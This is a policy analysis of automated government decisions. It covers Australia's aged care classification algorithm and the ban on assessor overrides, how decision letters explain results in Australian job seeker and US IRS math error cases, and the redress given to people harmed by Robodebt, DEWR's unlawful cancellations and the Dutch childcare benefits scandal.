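Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm that does not involve artificial intelligence or machine learning. That is mostly right, but the part that handles compounding factors probably resembles a simple learned model. According to an internal email of October 2025, the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out only how the algorithm treats a person's abilities and the help they already have. The compounding factors depend on regression equations, which the Rules leave out. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a weight and adds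 up the results. Statisticians normally fit the weights to past data, and the department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

The missing equations could determine a person's class. Suppose a simplified version of the tool gives a woman 46 points for her abilities and unmet needs. Class 4 starts at 50 points, and compounding factors can add 0 to 10. Her son could work out the 46 points from the Rules, but not whether she belonged in class 3 or class 4, a difference of A$7,731 a year.

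### Why nobody can choose a different class

Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate decides the class but must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. The department reads section 81-10 of the Rules as allowing no ongoing class except the one the algorithm produces. The job seeker case was different because the statute gave officials a choice, which the software left out.

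The software still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason. But the assessment manual that took effect with Support at Home limits its use to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. The department told assessors not to use it to move someone between classes, such as from class 3 to class 4, and planned to monitor its use. It made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though assessors can choose culturally appropriate tests for them.

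On the eve of the launch, the department's talking points for calls to assessment organisations presented these limits as a clarification. Assessors had expected to apply clinical judgement to the results, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, told the site that the final system betrayed the group's intentions. Yet a Senate inquiry heard that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, almost 18 months before the launch.

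The table shows what each person or body can do about a class that seems wrong.

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Assessor | Make sure the answers are accurate and complete |
| Assessment delegate | Send the assessment back to the assessor, or ask for an error to be corrected within 42 days of the decision |
| Department's reviewers | Reconsider the decision if the person asks in writing within 28 days of receiving it |
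| Tribunal | Make a fresh decision, under the same Rules |
| Ombudsman | Investigate and recommend |

In 2026, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing added the function for sending an assessment back, and its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) gives new guidance on it. Most of these options help when an answer in the assessment is wrong. Reviewers have changed some decisions, according to Aged Care Guide. But if every answer is right, reviewers and the tribunal may have no more freedom than the delegate to change the result.

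Suppose a man with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, can still walk and dress himself on the day of the interview. The assessor records this correctly and the tool places him in class 3. The assessor expects him to need help with washing, eating and moving within six months. Class 6, which has more than twice the budget, would fit those needs better, but there is no error to correct. He can ask for a reassessment when he gets worse, but according to ANAO, people waited 53.5 days on average for an assessment outside hospital in October 2025. He might then have to wait for the extra funding too.

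The example is invented, and the real tool may handle the disease better. But similar complaints have reached Parliament. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support, and was concerned that assessors could not override the algorithm.

### What the Ombudsman found

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the main issue, the algorithm itself.

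The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes. That finding does not depend on a breach of the law, which matters because the law prevents assessors from replacing a result. The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers produce a result.

The main recommendation was legislation to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

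On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that independent specialists could use it to recalculate people's results. Whether they can is a good test of openness, and running it would cost fairly little. The department could give an independent analyst the answers from 100 completed assessments, without names or results, and ask the analyst to work out the classes. If only 90 matched the department's results, the other 10 would help show what was missing from the published information.

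The October 2025 email described the algorithm as "not a black box model" that independent experts could therefore examine. A year later, the Ombudsman used almost the opposite phrase. Both descriptions make sense, because the department could look up its own equations but a family with a surprising result could not.

Even a perfect match in such a test would show only that the department had published the rules it uses. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one. The report is strong evidence that the public could not check the tool and that staff could not correct results that did not fit the person, but it does not show whether the tool was designed to underestimate people's needs. *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (Australian Greens, 2026) makes that more serious accusation,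 based on an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners*.

### What the department's trials can prove

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

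The timing also weakens the department's defence. The government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 assessments began, so their results cannot have informed the decision.

The 2023 trial provided the data for building the algorithm. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. It assessed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding, a trial period it considered prudent. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

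Taylor Fry also found that three tests, two for incontinence and one for depression, had each been taken by fewer than 3% of the 22,002 participants (about 660 people). It thought the others probably did not meet the criteria for taking them, which is reasonable. But a sample large enough to describe older Australians in general can still provide little information about people with less common problems, whom the tool may fit worst.

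Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the department never trialled the algorithm before its introduction. This is consistent with the department's 22,000 trials, which it described as trials of the questions. Testing whether older people and assessors can get through a questionnaire is different from testing whether the resulting budgets are right.

To find out how accurate the classes are, the department could have two assessors separately interview each of 500 randomly chosen applicants. A panel of experienced clinicians who had not seen the algorithm's result would then choose a class for each person. If the two interviews often led to different classes, the tool would be less consistent than the department hopes. If the panel usually chose a higher class, the tool would be underestimating needs. The clinicians would sometimes disagree with each other,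 so the department would have to compare the differences between the algorithm's results and the panel's choices with the differences among the clinicians.

### Should a person have the last word?

The department's best argument against letting assessors change the result is fairness between people. Aged care funding is limited, and a fixed formula gives the same class to everyone with the same answers. If assessors could change the result, two neighbours with the same needs might get different budgets because they had different assessors, or because a relative argued for one of them more effectively. Before its calls to assessment organisations, the department prepared answers to likely questions. One question was whether the algorithm would allow for hardship, and the prepared answer was that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding.

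Overrides would also tend to move people into higher classes, because few families would complain about receiving too much. Suppose 100,000 people were assessed in a year and assessors moved 5% of them from class 4 to class 5. Moving those 5,000 people would cost an extra A$50 million a year, enough to fund about 1,680 other people in class 4. This could still be right if the 5,000 needed the extra help more than the 1,680 needed a place, but assessors would not have to meet the people further back in the queue who lost out.

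Supporters of an override can reply that equal treatment does not require giving the same budget to two people with the same scores but different needs. An assessor may notice something in the home that none of the form's questions covers.

The formula is also only as consistent as the answers it receives, and two assessors may judge differently whether the same woman needs help in the shower. The aged care minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it, according to HelloCare (2026). When complaints about the results reached the national press, the department pointed to the assessors' answers, and the independent MP Monique Ryan said it had "missed the point", as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports. If assessors' answers are responsible for bad results, human judgement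 already affects who gets what, and the ban on overrides only stops assessors from using that judgement openly.

The ban on overrides could even make the data worse. An assessor who is sure that a result is wrong can still go back and record that the person struggles more than they do, and that false answer would look like any other in the files. The department says it will monitor the results to refine the algorithm, so it could end up adjusting the algorithm to fit exaggerated answers. Letting assessors override a result with a written reason would keep the answers accurate and show where the tool fails.

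On balance, the case for a limited override is stronger than the case for none. The Ombudsman's version sensibly gives the power to the delegate, who is less exposed to pressure from the family than the assessor who interviewed them. But its best-interests test is too loose. A bigger budget is nearly always in an older person's best interests, so the test could justify almost any increase. "Clinically inappropriate" is a better standard, particularly if the delegate must name the fact about the person that the tool did not take into account. The department could then compare how often each assessment organisation uses the power, and investigate any that uses it far more than the others.

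Changing a priority category needs a stricter test than changing a class. When the number of places is fixed, moving one person up the queue makes everyone they overtake wait longer. But a wrong category can also do great harm. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (June 2026) describes a man who died after the system had rated him a low priority. One such case cannot show that the rating was wrong when the system made it, or that a higher one would have saved him, but it is a good reason to let someone review a rating quickly when a person's health changes.

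### The slow return of human judgement

By June 2026 the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm, SBS News reported. That month HelloCare dismissed the government's proposed fix as a modest administrative change that would not restore human judgement. In July the Senate passed a bill to let qualified assessors intervene when the tool fails to reflect a person's real needs. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced the bill, and the Greens co-sponsored it. The government later moved to shut down debate on the bill, which stalled, according to Aged Care Insite.

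According to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), a Senate committee used its November 2026 interim report to call for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors could override the algorithm, and blamed flawed scoring for severe delays that pushed older people into hospital. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that the committee also wanted a review of how much older people pay towards their services.

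An override would shorten some people's waits but could not by itself shorten the queue, which depends mostly on how many places the government funds. The government released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 for the following year, according to Aged Care Insite. Some people who ended up in hospital may have been given the right class and priority but were still waiting for a place.

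The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Who it helps will depend on what the government counts as exceptional. A route limited to people with a few listed diseases would be easy to administer but would not help someone with an unusual combination of common conditions. If the route is open to anyone whose assessor can point to a relevant fact that the tool left out, it will come close to what the Ombudsman recommended.

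The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The new route will therefore open before anyone has measured how often the tool is wrong. The reviewers could use the route's early cases as evidence, provided the department records refusals as carefully as approvals.

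## What should a letter about an automated decision say?

Families disputing an aged care class, people with Robodebt debts and the 232 Dutch families could all ask someone to look again. Whether they could use that right well depended partly on the letter that gave them the result. Their complaints suggest that a person needs to know five things:

1. What the agency decided, and when. Toeslagen sent its parents five letters in four months, and only two of them were formal decisions.
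2. Which facts about them the agency used, such as the dates of a job.
3. How those facts led to the result. This was the gap in the Robodebt letters, which did not properly explain averaging.
4. What evidence would change the result, down to the month or the receipt.
5. How to challenge the decision and by when, and what happens in the meantime, for instance whether the agency will go on collecting the debt.

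### The letter that cancelled a payment

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the December report on Australia's penalties for job seekers, is a good test of this list. When a Services Australia officer rejects someone's excuse, the officer must record an explanation and the evidence for it. The officer then tells the person the outcome by telephone, and a letter follows.

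The Ombudsman looked at the template for the letter that cancels a payment. The only reason in it was that the person did not have a reasonable excuse for failing to meet a requirement in their plan. The officer had already written down why in the file, but the letter did not include that explanation.

A line in small print said that people who disagreed could ring for an explanation, and the information about review was in small print at the end. The letter also stated that it was a notice of a decision under social security law. To a lawyer, that phrase means that the person can take the decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal, but the Ombudsman suspected that it would mean almost nothing to many recipients.

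The table compares the template with the letter that the Ombudsman recommended.

| What the person needs | Template letter | Recommended letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency decided, and when | The cancellation | No specific recommendation |
| Which facts it used | Only that the person had not met a requirement | Why this person's case fell short |
| How they led to the result | "No reasonable excuse", without explanation | Reasons, and what counts as failing to give a reasonable excuse |
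| What evidence would change it | Nothing specific | Not mentioned directly |
| How to challenge it, by when, and what happens meanwhile | Review rights in small print | Review and appeal rights, with legal terms explained |

The Ombudsman wanted all this in writing because people may not take in bad news during a phone call and can show a letter to a community legal centre. Officers can also leave information out of a call. In one of the four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff viewed, the officer did not mention the right to a review, though four recordings are too few to show how often this happens. The template is stronger evidence because many people receive the same wording.

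The recommended letter would be much better, but it should also tell people what evidence could help them. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers who had providers and found that 51% were not capable of meeting the requirements in their job plans. In 60% of those cases, or roughly 1,170 people, the main reason was information that the person had only just disclosed. Some may have told their provider earlier without the provider recording it. Others probably did not know it mattered.

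Providers reported 18,170 failures by people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and Services Australia rejected 27% of these reports after talking to the person. The two most common reasons for rejection were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up at the wrong time or place. Services Australia could list these in its letters as examples of excuses it has accepted.

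A letter helps less when a payment stops before the person can respond. People in the Penalty Zone lose access to their payment as soon as the system records a failure, while people in the other zones first get five business days to respond. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR and Services Australia review this, and ideally give everyone the five days. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying the policy was for DEWR to decide. Someone who cannot pay for food this week needs the five days more than a clear explanation of why the payment stopped.

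### Who can change which decision?

Job seekers deal with a provider, DEWR and Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no clear and consistent public information about which provider decisions could be reviewed. DEWR told the Ombudsman that each person's job plan explains how to appeal against provider decisions that affect their payment. But other information from the agencies suggested that many provider decisions cannot be appealed.

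DEWR's complaints page had a heading for "Employment Services (including Workforce Australia) and Parent Pathways", which someone angry with their provider might not recognise as the right place. The pages emphasised "feedback" to improve services more than solving the person's problem, and they gave little idea of what a complaint could achieve. If someone wrote to Services Australia about a provider instead, its standard reply thanked them for their feedback and suggested contacting "the relevant agency", without naming DEWR.

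A letter could give much of the missing information in a few lines. A job seeker can dispute a demerit with the provider or DEWR. They can ask Services Australia to review a suspension, a job plan or a financial penalty, and then go to the tribunal. Nobody can review the capability assessment that can put someone in the Penalty Zone. Stating this in the letter would at least prompt people to prepare for the assessment.

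### Letters about compensation

DEWR made similar mistakes when it wrote to the 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. Its first letter, in June 2025, was titled "Review of a previous payment cancellation decision". It did not give the date of the cancellation or the reasons for it, although some of the cancellations were more than three years old. A person who had lost payments more than once might not have known which cancellation DEWR meant or which old bills or bank statements to look for.

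DEWR later invited 361 people to send more information because its own records did not show that they had lost out. Only 54 did, and DEWR then recommended compensation for 37 of them. Those who did not reply may have moved, had nothing to add or given up on the department. The figures do not show how many of them would have answered a better letter, but the success of those who replied suggests that a better letter was worth trying.

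The final letter to people who were going to receive money left out the amount, which Services Australia was to send separately. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have included the amount and the calculation in its own letter. Without them, a person could not judge whether the sum was right or whether to claim for other losses, such as the cost of a loan.

### How the IRS changes a tax return

In the United States, the IRS can change a tax return without hearing from the taxpayer first. Its systems check returns for errors, such as a wrong addition, a deduction above the legal limit, or a child's Social Security number that does not match government records, and staff review some of the returns with errors. The IRS can correct the figure, charge the extra tax or cut the refund, and explain the change afterwards in a math error notice.

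Congress originally allowed this for mistakes as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Part I*. It later extended this to inconsistent entries and missing or mismatched identification numbers.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Notices* (2022) describes the ordinary procedure, which is slower and safer for the taxpayer. The IRS asks for documents, proposes a change, and lets the taxpayer appeal within the agency. If the taxpayer still disagrees, the IRS sends a formal notice giving them 90 days to go to the US Tax Court, the only court that will hear the case before they pay.

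A taxpayer who objects to a math error notice within 60 days of the IRS sending it does not need to give evidence. The IRS must cancel the change, and if it still thinks the tax is due, it has to follow the ordinary procedure. Taxpayers can use this right only if they know about it and its deadline.

After 60 days, the taxpayer generally loses the chance to go to the Tax Court. They have to pay any tax due, ask for a refund and, if the IRS refuses, sue in another federal court. IRS staff can still reverse the change if the taxpayer proves that the original return was right, and someone facing seizure of their property may be able to dispute the tax at a special hearing, but both are harder than calling the IRS within the 60 days.

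The IRS usually sends several million math error notices a year, and the pandemic increased the number sharply. From January to 15 July, it made 628,997 math error corrections in 2020 and about 9 million in 2021. About 7.4 million of the 2021 corrections concerned the Recovery Rebate Credit, which let people claim pandemic payments they had not received. In 2022, the IRS had sent 9.4 million notices by 7 April.

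### Five possible reasons for one mistake

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Error Part II* gives the example of a mother who claims the credit for her child and accidentally swaps two digits of the child's Social Security number. The IRS removes the credit and sends a notice with five possible reasons:

- a dependant's Social Security number was missing or incomplete;
- a dependant's last name did not match IRS records;
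- a dependant was too old;
- her income was too high;
- she calculated the amount incorrectly.

None of these clearly describes her mistake, because the number was neither missing nor incomplete. She might reasonably check all five, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the IRS had made an error or that she could do nothing about it.

The IRS had better information than it gave her. Its staff can call up the codes for the errors on a return, along with the taxpayer's figures and the computer's corrected ones, according to the IRS's *General Math Error Procedures* (2026), a staff manual. If she got through by phone, an employee could look up the reason. But in the first half of 2021 the IRS's main account lines had a "level of service" of 16%, and a year later the figure for the lines for people with these notices was just under 10%.

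More than five million notices in 2021 also left out the 60-day limit. The omission probably did not make them invalid, because the law set the limit without requiring the IRS to mention it. After the Taxpayer Advocate Service raised the problem, the IRS agreed to send new letters giving people another 60 days to object. The Advocate Service understood that these letters would still not explain why the IRS had cut the credit, so they would not help people decide whether to object.

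### What the 2025 law requires

Congress passed the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act (2025), often shortened to the IRS MATH Act, without a recorded fight: the House approved it by voice vote and the Senate unanimously. Some accounts date its signing to December, but the U.S. Government Publishing Office (2025) lists it as Public Law 119-39 of 25 November 2025. Under the Act, a notice must:

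- describe the error in plain language, with its type, the section of the tax code and the line of the return;
- show the calculation of every resulting change, for instance to taxable income, credits and the refund;
- give the deadline for objecting on page 1, next to the taxpayer's address, in bold 14-point type;
- give the number of an automated telephone service for ordering account records.

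The IRS must list every error it finds and may no longer send a list of possible errors. It must also send a similar explanation when it cancels a change, and it must let people object in writing, electronically, by telephone or in person.

These rules apply to notices sent after 25 November 2026, 12 months after the Act became law. They have been in force for only a few days, so it is too early to know whether the notices have improved. The IRS revised its staff manual on 19 November 2026, with effect from 15 December, and none of the 42 listed changes mentions the Act. This is only weak evidence of slow preparation, because the manual mainly guides staff who deal with taxpayers' replies. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *TAS Systemic Advocacy Objectives* still includes better math error notices and procedures among its 11 aims for the 2027 fiscal year.

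The Act covers the decision, the reasoning and the deadline well. It does not require the IRS to tell people what evidence would help, that they can object without evidence, or what they lose after 60 days. The explanations it requires may also sometimes leave out facts people need. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025) gives a model explanation, in which the IRS reduces the credit on line 30 because its records show that the taxpayer already received the full amount. This is much better than listing five possible reasons, but a taxpayer who never received the money would also need the payment's date, amount and destination account to find out what happened.

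### Two letters about the same change

Suppose a mother claims a hypothetical credit of $1,000 for each of her two children but miscopies one child's Social Security number. The tax office's software removes half the credit. The first letter is modeled on the older notices.

> 4 December 2026
>
> We changed the child credit on your 2025 tax return because of one or more of the following:
>
> - a Social Security number was missing or invalid;
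> - a child was over the age limit;
> - your income was over the limit;
> - you worked out the amount incorrectly.
>
> You owe $650. Please call us if you have questions.

The second covers all five needs, using the American rules on objections.

> 4 December 2026. **Tell us by 2 February 2027 if you disagree.** On 2 December our computer cut the child credit on line 19 of your 2025 tax return from $2,000 to $1,000, so instead of getting a $350 refund, you now owe $650. You claimed $1,000 each for Maya and Leo. We removed Leo's $1,000 because the Social Security number you gave for him, which ends in 4471, doesn't match the government's record, and we can only pay the credit if the numbers match. We changed nothing else. Please check Leo's Social Security card. If you copied the number wrongly, call us with the right one and we will restore the credit. If the card does show 4471, send us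 a copy. You can also object without evidence, by phone, online, by letter or in person. If you do so by 2 February, we must cancel the $650 charge. We may then review your claim, and you can take our decision to the Tax Court before paying. After 2 February you will usually have to pay first and then sue for a refund. We will not collect the $650 before 2 February.

The first letter gives the mother four things to check and no deadline, whereas after the second she needs one card and perhaps one telephone call.

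### What detail costs

The second letter has about 200 words, more than three times as many as the first, but it still fits on a page. Real cases can be more complicated, because a change in income may affect deductions, several credits and the final tax, and the Act requires the IRS to itemise them all. The itemised table should probably go on page 2, with the reason and the deadline on page 1. The section of the tax code can also go on page 2, since it will help an adviser more than the taxpayer.

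Long letters are harder for people who read poorly or are reading in a second language. Of the job seekers whose payments DEWR unlawfully cancelled, 24% had at least one recorded vulnerability, a category that includes serious difficulty with literacy and language as well as illness and homelessness. Short sentences help, but simplifying too much can make a letter harder to act on, for example by replacing "Social Security number" with "Leo's details". Agencies can keep a necessary legal term and explain it, as the Ombudsman recommended.

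Detailed reasons can also put people at risk. A penalty letter that explains why an officer rejected an excuse might mention an illness or violence at home, and the person's partner might open the letter. In such cases the agency should ask the person how they want to receive the full reasons.

A clear letter will lead some people with no real case to object, and the IRS must cancel the charge for anyone who asks in time, then decide whether to examine the claim. But vague letters also create work. If one in ten of the 9 million taxpayers whose returns were corrected in the first half of 2021 had called for ten minutes to ask what the notice meant, the calls would have taken 150,000 hours to answer. The Taxpayer Advocate Service predicts that specific notices will reduce calls and lead taxpayers to send the right documents the first time. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it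 under the new law.

A clear letter also does not justify using the quick procedure for harder questions. It is easy to explain and check whether a number matches a record, but whether a child lived with a parent for most of the year may depend on school records, neighbours and a custody dispute. The parent would have 60 days to respond to a decision that the IRS had already made. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Purple Book* (2026), its yearly list of proposals for new laws, therefore recommends limiting the procedure to clear-cut categories that Congress has specified.

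A letter should be up to date and arrive in time for the recipient to act on it. In February 2025, seven months after DEWR had paused cancellations, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that their next failure could lead to cancellation. In the United States, the 60 days start when the IRS sends the notice, so a taxpayer who has moved may lose most of them before the notice arrives.

The IRS MATH Act requires the IRS to begin a trial of certified or registered mail, with electronic confirmation of receipt, by late May 2027. The IRS must then report to Congress on how the trial affected taxpayers' responses and how many charges it cancelled. The Act does not require the IRS to choose recipients at random, but the IRS should do so. If it sends certified letters mainly about large sums, more people may reply simply because they have more to lose. Certified mail could reduce replies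 if people who are out at work miss the delivery and never collect the letter, so the IRS should send an ordinary copy at the same time.

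## What redress did people receive?

A clear letter can help someone get a wrong decision changed, but by then they may have gone weeks without income or paid a debt they never owed. Redress can take four forms:

- repayment of money that the agency took or withheld;
- compensation for what happened as a result, such as interest on a loan, an illness or the loss of a home;
- an apology, in which the agency accepts responsibility;
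- a change to the law, software or procedure, which protects the next person.

Suppose an agency wrongly withholds A$1,500 of a woman's benefit. She borrows money for the rent, pays A$300 in interest and loses her flat anyway. Repaying the A$1,500 would correct the agency's accounts but leave her A$300 worse off and with nowhere to live.

The table compares three large repair programmes.

| | Australian job seekers | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
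|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act first? | The department, then 361 people with thin files | The agency for refunds, the person for compensation under the second settlement | The parent, who had to apply |
| Which losses counted? | The lost benefit; anything else needed a second claim | The money collected, and later distress, illness and other losses | A flat €30,000, and more if the parent's losses were greater |
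| How long did it take? | Up to three years and two months before the first letter | Nearly four years for a refund of a 2016 debt, and up to twelve for some compensation | Still unfinished after six years |
| Did enforcement stop during the dispute? | No, the payment stopped at once | No, collection went on until staff had classified the debt | No, the benefit ended before officials had checked the evidence |

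### Compensation for the job seekers

DEWR first searched its own records on all 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, these records were enough for DEWR to recommend compensation for 603 people without asking them for anything. DEWR asked the other 361 for more information, which led to payments for 37 of them. A second search of its records led to payments for 11 more.

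By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended 651 payments totalling A$936,124.80, an average of about A$1,440, and 604 people had been paid. Another 313 people had been offered nothing.

The payments covered at least the benefit that the person had missed. Anyone who had also paid interest on a loan or a penalty for late rent had to make a separate claim, and by 1 December nobody had done so. More than a few people probably had such costs, since they had gone four weeks without an income that was already below the poverty line. Some may not have claimed because they had no receipts or no energy for another form.

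DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had properly considered whether to cancel it. It reasoned that the federal scheme for people harmed by poor administration requires considering each person's actual loss. This reasoning has some merit, because an official might have lawfully cancelled some of the payments, and compensating those people would leave them better off than if DEWR had followed the law.

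The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the mistake, some of the cancellations were more than three years old, and DEWR was asking people who had lost their income to find the evidence. Even if an official might have lawfully cancelled a payment, the actual cancellation was unlawful and immediately left the person short of money. The Ombudsman wanted DEWR to help people describe all their losses, including stress, before deciding how much to pay.

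DEWR's test is also difficult to apply when the file contains little information. In 2022, nobody asked the man who overslept and arrived five hours late for his appointment whether he could pay his rent. Three years later, the reviewer finds nothing about his rent in the file and asks him for the information, which is missing because of the mistake DEWR is trying to repair.

DEWR could have paid everyone unless the file contained good evidence that a careful official would have cancelled anyway, though the Ombudsman did not recommend this. At the average amount, paying the remaining 313 people would have cost about A$450,000, and DEWR would have saved some of the cost of writing to them and reviewing their replies.

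First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. DEWR should have asked First Nations organisations how best to reach these people before relying on replies to a letter.

### Losing the payment before the argument

Compensation would matter less if people kept their payments while they disputed a penalty. The Ombudsman called the immediate suspension of payments in the Penalty Zone unfair because the financial pressure makes it harder for people to defend themselves.

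A suspension generally lasts until the person meets a "reconnection requirement", such as going to a new appointment, or the provider accepts their reason. Someone whose provider has wrongly recorded a missed appointment can dispute the record or attend a new appointment. If they need the money for food, they will probably attend the new appointment. That restarts the payment but does not show that the original record was wrong, and the record can still lead to a penalty.

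Suspensions are far more common than penalties. In 2023–24 providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people. Fewer than 1% of them (6,895) went on to receive a financial penalty. Services Australia rejected more than a quarter of the failures that providers reported in the Penalty Zone, so many suspensions had no good basis.

People can receive their full payment once a suspension ends, but a landlord may not wait for the back payment. Suspension prompts people to make contact quickly, and giving them the five days that the Ombudsman proposed would keep most of that pressure, since the payment would still stop on the sixth day. Services Australia left the question to DEWR. DEWR then accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

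### Robodebt: refunds and two settlements

Robodebt harmed far more people, but the first step in redress was simpler because the agency could return the money it had collected. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment on the second settlement, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each.

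The refunds that the government promised in May 2020 did not cover the consequences of paying, and people had to sue to be compensated for those. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, began in November 2019. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million for people who had paid something towards an averaged debt. Shared among 381,000 people, that is an average of less than A$300 each.

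The Robodebt Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the settlement. They argued that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This is the basis of a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that is difficult to prove. The parties settled in September 2025, before the court ruled on the argument, and Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

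The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. The new amount is made up of A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. A company that helped fund the litigation receives A$35 million from the compensation money.

Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment:

- People from whom the government collected more than they owed can take A$1,750 without providing any evidence.
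- People who paid nothing, or no more than they turned out to owe, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss.
- An individual assessment can cover financial losses, up to A$20,000 for some kinds of distress, up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and aggravated damages with no upper limit.

Ms D's debt, which was based on averaging, fell from A$2,203 to A$332 once she found her payslips. Someone with the same reduction who had already paid A$1,000 can take the A$1,750. Someone who had paid only the A$332 must prove a loss to get A$1,000, even though they may have spent just as long looking for payslips.

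The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. It excludes people who answered the first letter with their own pay figures and received a debt calculated from those. This exclusion makes legal sense because the software did not average their income, but these people had to do the same work under the same scheme.

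Only people who registered can receive anything from the class action settlement. The deadline was 6 March 2026, and late registrations closed on 15 May. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them qualify, they are fewer than three in ten of the people with unlawful debts.

The government could have identified many of the others, because it holds the debt records and sent the registration notices. But paying A$1,750 to all 381,000 people who had money taken would have cost about A$667 million, more than the whole compensation fund. Dividing the fund equally among them, after the funder's share, would have given each about A$1,150 and left nothing for those who became seriously ill. Registration leaves more for the people who come forward, but they are not necessarily those the scheme harmed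 most. Any money left over goes back to the government.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. Someone who became ill after a debt notice in late 2016 could wait almost twelve years for compensation.

### The Dutch recovery operation

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised a flat €30,000 to every parent harmed by the childcare benefits scandal. Parents did not have to prove how much they had lost, but someone who had repaid €2,000 received as much as someone who had lost a house. A large flat sum also gives people with doubtful claims a good reason to apply, and officials have to check every application.

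About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials then did a full assessment of each parent's file, which could lead to a higher payment. Nearly all of these assessments were finished by the end of 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). However, parents had to claim separately for further damage, such as poor health. Almost 14,000 parents had objected after the assessment went against them.

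People soon complained about the repair process too. The national ombudsman, Van Zutphen, investigated the recovery organisation in *Klacht gegrond, maar geen oplossing* ("Complaint upheld, but no solution"). The magazine Linda reported that he found the organisation had dealt with fewer complaints between March and July while its workload was growing, and that parents could not find out when anyone would look at their case. Toeslagen had already left these parents waiting for years without an explanation.

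Parents claiming further damage can now choose between two routes, which follow the same principles. They can describe what happened to them to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which then works out an amount, or they can list their losses themselves on the government website MijnHerstel. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long. The ministry had hoped that more parents would use the website. After their experience with Toeslagen, many may not want to fill in another government form, or may want somebody to listen to them.

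In September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. The required rate implies roughly 10,000 outstanding cases, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 300 a month. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, by the MP Moinat (2026), cites a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims.

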